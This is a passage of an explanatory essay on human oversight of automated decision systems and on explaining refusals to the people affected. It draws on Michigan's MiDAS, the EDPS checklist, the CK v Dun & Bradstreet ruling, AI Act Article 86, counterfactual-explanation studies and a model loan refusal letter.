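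The comparison could also understate what investigators achieved, because it leaves out the accusations they dropped. Suppose 85 of every 100 accusations were false in both groups, and investigators upheld all 15 true ones. If 44% of their findings were wrong, they also upheld about 12 false accusations and dropped the other 73. The published figures fit this scenario, but they would also fit if investigators had received easier cases and dropped none.

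The reasons for the reversals are more informative. In May 2017 the agency had re-examined about half of the cases with staff involvement, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists why it had reversed 6,872 of them:

- 72% because the agency had spread wages evenly over a whole quarter
- 15% because it had obtained new information from the claimant
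- 7.5% because information had arrived after the original decision
- 5% because there had been no overpayment
- 0.5% because the state's hearing system had sent the case back

So the main fault was the same kind of averaging as in Robodebt. Staff could also make fraud findings, but they used the same decision rules as MiDAS, so an investigator who applied those rules carefully would have repeated the error. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the averaging, which probably prevented more wrong findings than reading each file more closely would have.

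It is also unclear how much staff did in individual cases. The system showed human involvement only if someone edited the file. In one claimant's case, an agency witness said an examiner had made the fraud findings. But the file carried the label for automatic steps, and its status had changed several times within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

### Can human review legitimise a bad system?

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can legitimise bad systems. If people can't reliably correct an algorithm's errors, the requirement reassures the public without protecting anyone. An organisation can introduce an otherwise unacceptable system and blame the reviewer when it fails. Green would instead require public agencies, before they introduce an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

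The EDPS shares much of this concern and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. The EDPS also warns against scapegoating the reviewer and wants each failure to lead to an investigation of its underlying causes.

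Surveys can add to the false reassurance. In the UK survey that the ICO cites, 67% of organisations using AI reported checking its outputs significantly, and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported levels of checking, and they don't measure how many errors the organisations find.

Defenders of human review reply that it can work under certain conditions. The EDPS lists four from earlier research: the reviewer must have a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to override it, and the intention to prevent harm. In Michigan, it is doubtful that reviewers had enough information or the freedom to override decisions. The case is therefore stronger evidence against how the agency organised its review than against human review in general.

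The reply is convincing only if organisations test the EDPS's conditions. Otherwise, anyone can defend a failed review by saying it should have been organised better. Green's demand for evidence beforehand is therefore compatible with those conditions, and gives organisations a reason to meet them before relying on reviewers.

### Time, authority and a second opinion

The EDPS turned its conditions into a self-assessment checklist in May 2026. Because organisations assess themselves, ticking every box does not prove that their reviewers catch errors, but several items are specific enough for an outsider to verify.

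To give reviewers enough time, the checklist calls for a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during review. Reviewers who make high-stakes or distressing decisions should also have breaks to recover. The lender could set a realistic quota by timing how long its reviewers need to compare a file with the original documents. If that takes 20 minutes, a reviewer assigned 60 files in an eight-hour shift can check only 24.

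The EDPS wants job descriptions to state that reviewers may override the system. It also wants reviewers to be able to stop the whole system, without risking reprisals, if they suspect a general fault. But formal permission is not enough. Advisers in Poland's employment service could change the category that an algorithm had assigned to a jobseeker, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

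Even a small difference in effort can discourage overrides. A consulting firm that advised Michigan's agency proposed that examiners review the system's recommendations but get a manager's approval for any decision that contradicted one, which would make disagreeing more work than agreeing. An organisation that wants managers to check decisions could have them check a sample of agreements too.

For decisions with serious effects, the checklist requires more than one person to assess the case independently. The second reviewer should not know what the first decided, and the organisation needs a procedure for settling disagreements. In the mammography study, very experienced radiologists were wrong 54.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. If two of them made mistakes independently at that rate, both would be wrong about 30% of the time (0.545²). But if both had seen the same wrong suggestion,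 they would probably make the same mistake more often than that, so the second reviewer should also decide before seeing the system's output.

The EDPS also recommends occasionally testing how reviewers decide without the system, to see whether they still have the skill to disagree with it. Rotating reviewers between tasks can help keep the work from becoming routine.

### What a low override rate means

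An override rate is the share of the system's decisions that reviewers change. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, an override rate of 5%. You can't tell from this rate alone whether the officers agreed because the system was usually right or because they rarely questioned it.

Suppose the invented lender's reviewer checks 1,000 refusals a month and overturns 20, all of them correctly. The reviewer has caught nearly all the wrong refusals if there were 22, but has missed 180 if there were 200. The monthly report shows an override rate of 2% in both cases.

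Planted errors can reveal the difference. The lender adds 50 invented files to the queue, each with a known mistake, such as another person's missed payment or nine months' income divided by twelve. It makes sure that these files can't affect real applicants and records how many mistakes the reviewer finds. If planted and real errors are equally hard to spot, dividing the 20 real overrides by the share of planted errors found gives an estimate of all the wrong refusals:

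| Planted errors found | Share found | Estimated wrong refusals | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 20 / 0.9 ≈ 22 | 2 |
| 5 of 50 | 10% | 20 / 0.1 = 200 | 180 |

The second estimate is very uncertain because the reviewer found only 5 out of 50. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%, which means between about 90 and 460 wrong refusals. Even 90 would be a reason to change the review.

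A lender can test reviewers by planting wrong refusals among their files. It also has to plant correct refusals and count how many the reviewer wrongly overturns, because a reviewer who overturned everything would find every planted error. The planted files should look ordinary and arrive at unpredictable times. Airport security uses this method, inserting images of fictional threats into X-ray scans and telling screeners immediately whether they spotted them. Planting too many errors could make the test misleading, because reviewers may look harder when they expect to find errors.

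Sampled logs make it possible to check reviewers on real cases. Suppose a second reviewer independently examines the same 1,000 refusals and finds 24 wrong ones, including 12 of the 20 that the first reviewer found. The first reviewer caught half of the second's 24, which suggests that the first reviewer's 20 are about half of all the wrong refusals, or about 40 in total. Together they found 32, so both missed about 8. If both reviewers tend to overlook the same errors, the true total is higher.

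The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is less certain. When reviewers sample decisions after they are made, the people affected may already have lost money, and errors outside the sample remain uncorrected unless the organisation looks for similar cases.

The lender should also record every override and the reason for it, and later check whether the override was right. If reviewers approve applicants from one group more readily than similar applicants from another, they may be introducing bias themselves.

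Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch faults the organisation already recognises. Michigan's agency would have had no reason to plant a file with averaged wages, because it considered averaging correct. Its investigators could have found every planted error and still wrongly accused thousands of people.

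## Explaining a decision to the person affected

A Michigan claimant who knew the agency had spread her wages over a whole quarter could have told it which weeks she had worked. A good explanation gives the affected person enough information to notice a mistake like this. It must also be much shorter than a reviewer's file, because she has no access to the system and may have no training in how it works.

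### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading European case on such explanations is CK's dispute with the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, whose rating led a phone operator to refuse her a contract of 10 euros a month. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment, and the company went to court, claiming trade secrecy. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the GDPR. Telling CK that it had given certain data "equal weighting" did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score.

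The company still gave CK no explanation, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she already had enough information. She sued the city. After the Vienna court's expert listed the four items to disclose, the court asked the EU's highest court how to interpret Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The EU court answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK's first victory.

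The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the provision gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result in their own case. Scholars had long disagreed about whether this right existed, partly because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble. The Court reasoned that people can't properly use their Article 22 right to contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

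The company therefore has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used. It must do so even if the system is complex. The description must be concise and easy to understand, which rules out a complex formula or a detailed account of every step. For example, a student would learn nothing from the 941 weights of the law school network.

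The requirement to explain what the company "actually applied" mattered in CK's case because the good score the company disclosed to her did not match the assessment behind the refusal. The Court held that if the company had withheld the real assessment, CK could demand access to it. The company would also have to explain why the two results differed. A counterfactual based on the disclosed score would have been useless, because someone with that score presumably needed no change to get the contract.

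The ruling did not end the dispute. The Vienna court still had to decide what the company must give CK.

### What paragraph 62 allows

The judgment addresses counterfactuals in one sentence, in paragraph 62. The Court wrote that the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to inform CK how far a variation in CK's data would have led to a different result. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), similarly says that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

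This permits counterfactuals but does not require them. "Could" leaves the assessment to the national court, and "inter alia" means other kinds of explanation may also be enough. A company therefore can't be sure that sending a counterfactual satisfies the rule, but it doesn't break the rule by explaining its decision clearly in another way.

The wording also covers more than a search for the nearest change. The lender could tell the applicant that each missed payment lowered her score by 40 points, or that no length of time at her address would have been enough on its own. Both statements describe how much different data would have changed the result.

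A single counterfactual probably falls short of what the Court requires elsewhere in the judgment. Under paragraph 61, an applicant must be able to understand which of her data the lender used. If she is told only "With 514 euros more income, you would have received the loan", she does not learn that the lender also used her payment history. She also cannot use the counterfactual to check the data. The Court pointed to a separate part of Article 15 for checking data, one that entitles people to a copy of their personal data.

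### When the company claims a trade secret

The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides whether the person gets all, some or none of it. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court also ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

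This lets someone who can read the formula compare it with the company's explanation. But the applicant depends on an authority or court taking up her case, and few people would go through years of proceedings over a contract worth 10 euros a month. Most applicants would benefit more from a clear explanation at the start. A counterfactual can help because it gives them information they can use and doesn't reveal the whole formula.

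### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains its own right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deploying organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including creditworthiness assessment. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

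Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, therefore questioned what Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but concluded that it could still be useful. It is most clearly useful when people make decisions with the help of AI. If a loan officer weighs the score of 282 against an interview and bank statements, the decision may not be automated enough for the GDPR's right to apply, but Article 86 would still let the applicant ask what part the score played.

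BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Court's reading of "meaningful" should also apply to Article 86. It wants explanations to show people whether an organisation may have broken the law, for example by using biased data or failing to provide human oversight. It also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. Both proposals would make complaints easier, but the first would be hard to achieve because the organisation under suspicion writes the explanation. A lender might not know that its data are biased, and if it did, it would have a strong reason not to disclose this.

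People probably cannot use Article 86 yet. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Article 86 still has the general start date of 2 August 2026, but the right exists only for high-risk systems, so it probably has no effect until the classification rules apply. Even then, a system already in use will be exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that makes no significant design changes to its old scoring system could therefore avoid Article 86 for years, though the GDPR would still apply.

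### Britain, Quebec and Australia

In the UK, people don't have to ask for an explanation of a significant automated decision. The ICO's draft guidance says organisations must give them information about their own case instead of repeating the general privacy notice. This information should cover which factors contributed, whether the organisation used profiling, and whether data from another organisation influenced the decision. That last item could lead the refused applicant to the credit bureau that supplied her payment history. When the organisation announces the result, it should also explain how to challenge the decision. The ICO also argues that people who get unclear information may request reviews they don't need.

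Quebec's private-sector privacy law has required similar information since September 2023, and it covers most of what a good refusal letter should contain. A business must tell people that software alone made a decision about them, no later than when it announces the decision. If they ask, it must also tell them which personal information it used, the reasons for the decision, the principal factors and parameters behind it, and their right to have that personal information corrected. The business must also let them present their observations to an employee who can review the decision.

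Australia's new rules, which start on 10 December 2026, are much weaker for this purpose. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use for significant decisions, and what kinds of decisions the programs make or contribute to substantially and directly. The policy is the same for everyone, so a refused applicant might learn that the lender uses payment histories but not that hers lowered her score by 80 points. Under such a rule, a Robodebt recipient could have read that the department used tax data without learning that it had averaged her income.

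### American notices of reasons

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to state the principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. A lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. But the official commentary on the regulation does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

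The commentary accepts several methods of choosing the reasons. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who were at or just above the threshold. Suppose the averages at the invented lender are as follows:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −80 | −60 | −20 |
| Income | 120 | 130 | −10 |
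| Time at the address | 12 | 20 | −8 |
| Debt ratio | −70 | −64 | −6 |

If the lender gives three reasons, they will include her time at the address but not her debts. Yet lower debt payments alone could have got her the loan, while more time at the address never could have on its own. The reasons show where she compares badly with people who were approved, so she shouldn't read them as a list of things to change.

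The CFPB had issued guidance on how the duty applies to new technology. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with complex algorithms. As the law firm Krieg DeVault describes the CFPB's position, a lender can't excuse itself because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". In a second circular, from 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to pick a reason from a sample form if it wasn't the real one.

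On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including its circulars on algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*) and sample forms (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). According to NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the CFPB did not dispute the content of any of the documents in its withdrawal notice. Lenders must still give specific reasons because that duty is in Regulation B itself, but they now have less official guidance on how to meet it.

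In April 2026 the CFPB also amended Regulation B, effective 21 July. None of the three major changes listed in Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) concerns notices of reasons, but one could make the notices less useful. The CFPB now takes the position that the Act does not cover "disparate impact", meaning harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. An applicant whose notice mentions her time at the address might suspect that this criterion disadvantages recent immigrants, but she would now find it harder to use the notice in a claim under the Act.

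The table compares what the refused applicant would learn under each set of rules, assuming that it applied to her.

| Rules | Does she have to ask? | What she would learn about her case |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes | Which data the lender used and how they led to the refusal |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, probably only from December 2027 |
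| UK GDPR, Article 22C | No | What the system decided, which factors contributed and how to contest the result |
| US Regulation B | Only if the lender tells her of the right to reasons instead of stating them | The principal reasons |
| Quebec's privacy law | Yes, except to learn that the decision was automated | The data, the reasons and the principal factors |
| Australia's new rules | No | Nothing |

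### Which changes people prefer

None of these laws specifies which counterfactual an organisation should send, and few researchers have asked the people who would receive it. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 review which found that only 21% of studies of counterfactual methods included user tests. It also cites two later experiments, with more than 330 people in total, in which counterfactuals helped people predict a system's output better than causal explanations or no explanation did.

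Choudhury and colleagues examined which counterfactuals people prefer. Most search methods treat the closest one as best. In a pilot study, 20 online workers read descriptions of 20 refused loan applications and chose between two changes that would each have led to approval. They preferred the closer one in 63.81% of cases.

The 64% figure applies only to pairs the researchers had selected because ordinary closeness favoured one change and their own measure, weighted by how difficult they thought each change would be, favoured the other. It doesn't show how often closeness predicts people's choices in general. Participants chose the option favoured by the weighted measure only about 36% of the time, so the researchers' guesses about what other people find difficult did worse than chance. One participant, for instance, would rather have moved from a private employer to a government job than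 asked for a smaller loan.

The main study replaced these guesses with each person's own preferences. Forty-one people had two interviews of about an hour each. In the first, they each made 25 choices between changes, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how difficult each person found each type of change. In the second, they chose between a change that was closest by the ordinary measure and one that was closer when weighted by their own estimates. They picked the personalised option 80.2% of the time.

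A small difference in weights can reverse the order of the options. In the simple search for the invented loan, raising the applicant's income had a distance of 1.27 and lowering her debt ratio had a distance of 1.9. If the same distance is half as hard for her to achieve in debt ratio as in income, halving the weight on debt ratio reduces its distance to 0.95, and lowering her debts becomes the better suggestion.

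People also rejected outright any change beyond certain limits. One participant would not consider a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another ruled out income rises of more than 20%, which would exclude the refused applicant's rise from 2,400 to 2,914 euros. Rounding the figures made almost no difference to people's choices.

The loans were imaginary, and the researchers had recruited participants largely through a US university, personal contacts and social media. The findings still support asking applicants what they could change before searching for advice to give them. But participants only chose between possible actions and had no opportunity to object that the lender's records were wrong, so the study can't show which counterfactual would best help people find an error.

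### Letting people ask a chatbot

In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) built a chatbot that explains a model's prediction of heart disease risk. The search tool DiCE finds changes that would lower the risk, and a language model turns them into step-by-step advice. Users can ask why a step would help, reject it as impractical or propose a change of their own.

Thirty-four people used the chatbot as if they were patients. Of these, 82% correctly identified the reasons for a risk score, 94% found ways to lower it and 88% worked out the effect of a particular change. These are good results, but no comparison group used plain counterfactuals, so it is unclear how much the chatbot contributed.

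The 14 participants with little or no experience of chatbots did worse on these tasks than the other 20. Only 29% of the less experienced group used the system's charts to verify its recommendations, compared with 65% of the more experienced group, although both groups reported similar trust. The people who need the most help may therefore be the least likely to notice bad advice.

The chatbot suggested changes only to factors that patients can modify. That makes sense for health advice, but a lender's chatbot with the same restriction would never tell an applicant that she would have been approved with one fewer missed payment. She could get useful advice from a long conversation about earning more without discovering an error in her payment history.

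### Three objections and their replies

This restriction illustrates a common objection to counterfactuals, that they encourage people to comply with decisions they should challenge. The explanation "Earn 514 euros more" takes the lender's records and rule as given and leaves the applicant to make any changes. It fails BEUC's standard because it doesn't help her recognise a violation of her rights.

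Helping people contest decisions was one of Wachter and colleagues' three aims, and a counterfactual about missed payments or race can help an applicant do so if the applicant receives it. But a lender has little incentive to send the counterfactuals most likely to cause complaints, so the rules for choosing them should prioritize those that point to possible errors over those that offer advice.

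Counterfactuals also don't justify the rule behind a decision, as the imagined deduction for applying after midnight shows. An organisation can give a justification alongside the counterfactual, but it may omit the justification if the law lets it. A sentence on why the lender uses a criterion would help, provided that an auditor can check the evidence behind it, because the applicant can't verify a claim about thousands of other borrowers.

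Organisations tend to worry more about gaming. An applicant who knows the criteria might take an unrecorded loan from a relative to pay off a recorded one, which would improve her score without reducing her debts. But much of what a lender might recommend does make repayment easier, such as earning more, which the lender can check against payslips. SCHUFA, a large credit bureau, publishes its points, so it evidently considers the risk acceptable. Lenders should look for a better alternative to any criterion that works only while it is secret.

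Decisions are harder to explain in fraud detection, because telling a fraudster that a slightly smaller claim would have escaped attention could defeat the purpose of the check. Article 86 allows exceptions in EU or national law, and the GDPR also permits some restrictions on people's rights. Even when these apply, the organisation can usually tell someone which records it used and how to correct them without disclosing what triggered the check.

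### A model letter

The letter below uses the original loan file and assumes that the lender operates in the EU. The lender, the dates and the evidence about missed payments are invented. The letter starts with the records and where they came from, so that the applicant can spot a wrong average or someone else's missed payment. The advice comes later and uses the income and limits from the lender's explanation card. The lender has run both counterfactuals on the version of the system that refused her.

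> 20 January 2026
>
> Dear applicant,
>
> Our software has refused your loan application. No member of staff took part in the decision. Your score was 282 points, and we approve loans at 320 or more.
>
> The software used these figures:
>
> - Income: 2,400 euros a month. We divided the 28,800 euros on your employer's statement for 2025 by 12. If you worked there for only part of the year, this figure is too low.
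> - Debt payments: 840 euros a month, according to your bank's records for December 2025. This is 35 per cent of the income above.
> - Missed payments: two, on 3 March and 2 June 2025. Both entries came from the credit bureau. We can tell you which companies reported them.
> - Time at your address: 24 months, according to your application.
>
> The main reasons for the refusal were your missed payments, which took 80 points off your score, and your debt payments, which took off 70. We count both because they helped to predict which of our borrowers failed to repay loans made in 2023 and 2024.
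>
> Please check the missed payments carefully. With one instead of two, you would have had 322 points and our system would have approved the loan.
>
> If all the figures are right, a higher income could also change the result. We tested your file with an income of 3,000 euros a month and the same debt payments, and our system approved it. If you apply for the same loan again by 20 January 2027, we will approve it as long as you:
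>
> - earn more than 2,950 euros a month
> - pay less than 870 euros a month on your debts
> - still live at your present address
> - have no further missed payments
>
> You don't have to wait or change anything to challenge this decision. Reply to this letter if a figure is wrong, if we have missed something or if you think the decision is unfair. You can send payslips, bank statements or other evidence, and you can ask for a copy of the data we hold about you. A trained member of staff who can approve the loan will review your case, and we will answer within one month.
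>
> You can also complain to the data protection authority or go to court.
>
> Yours faithfully,
>
> The lending team
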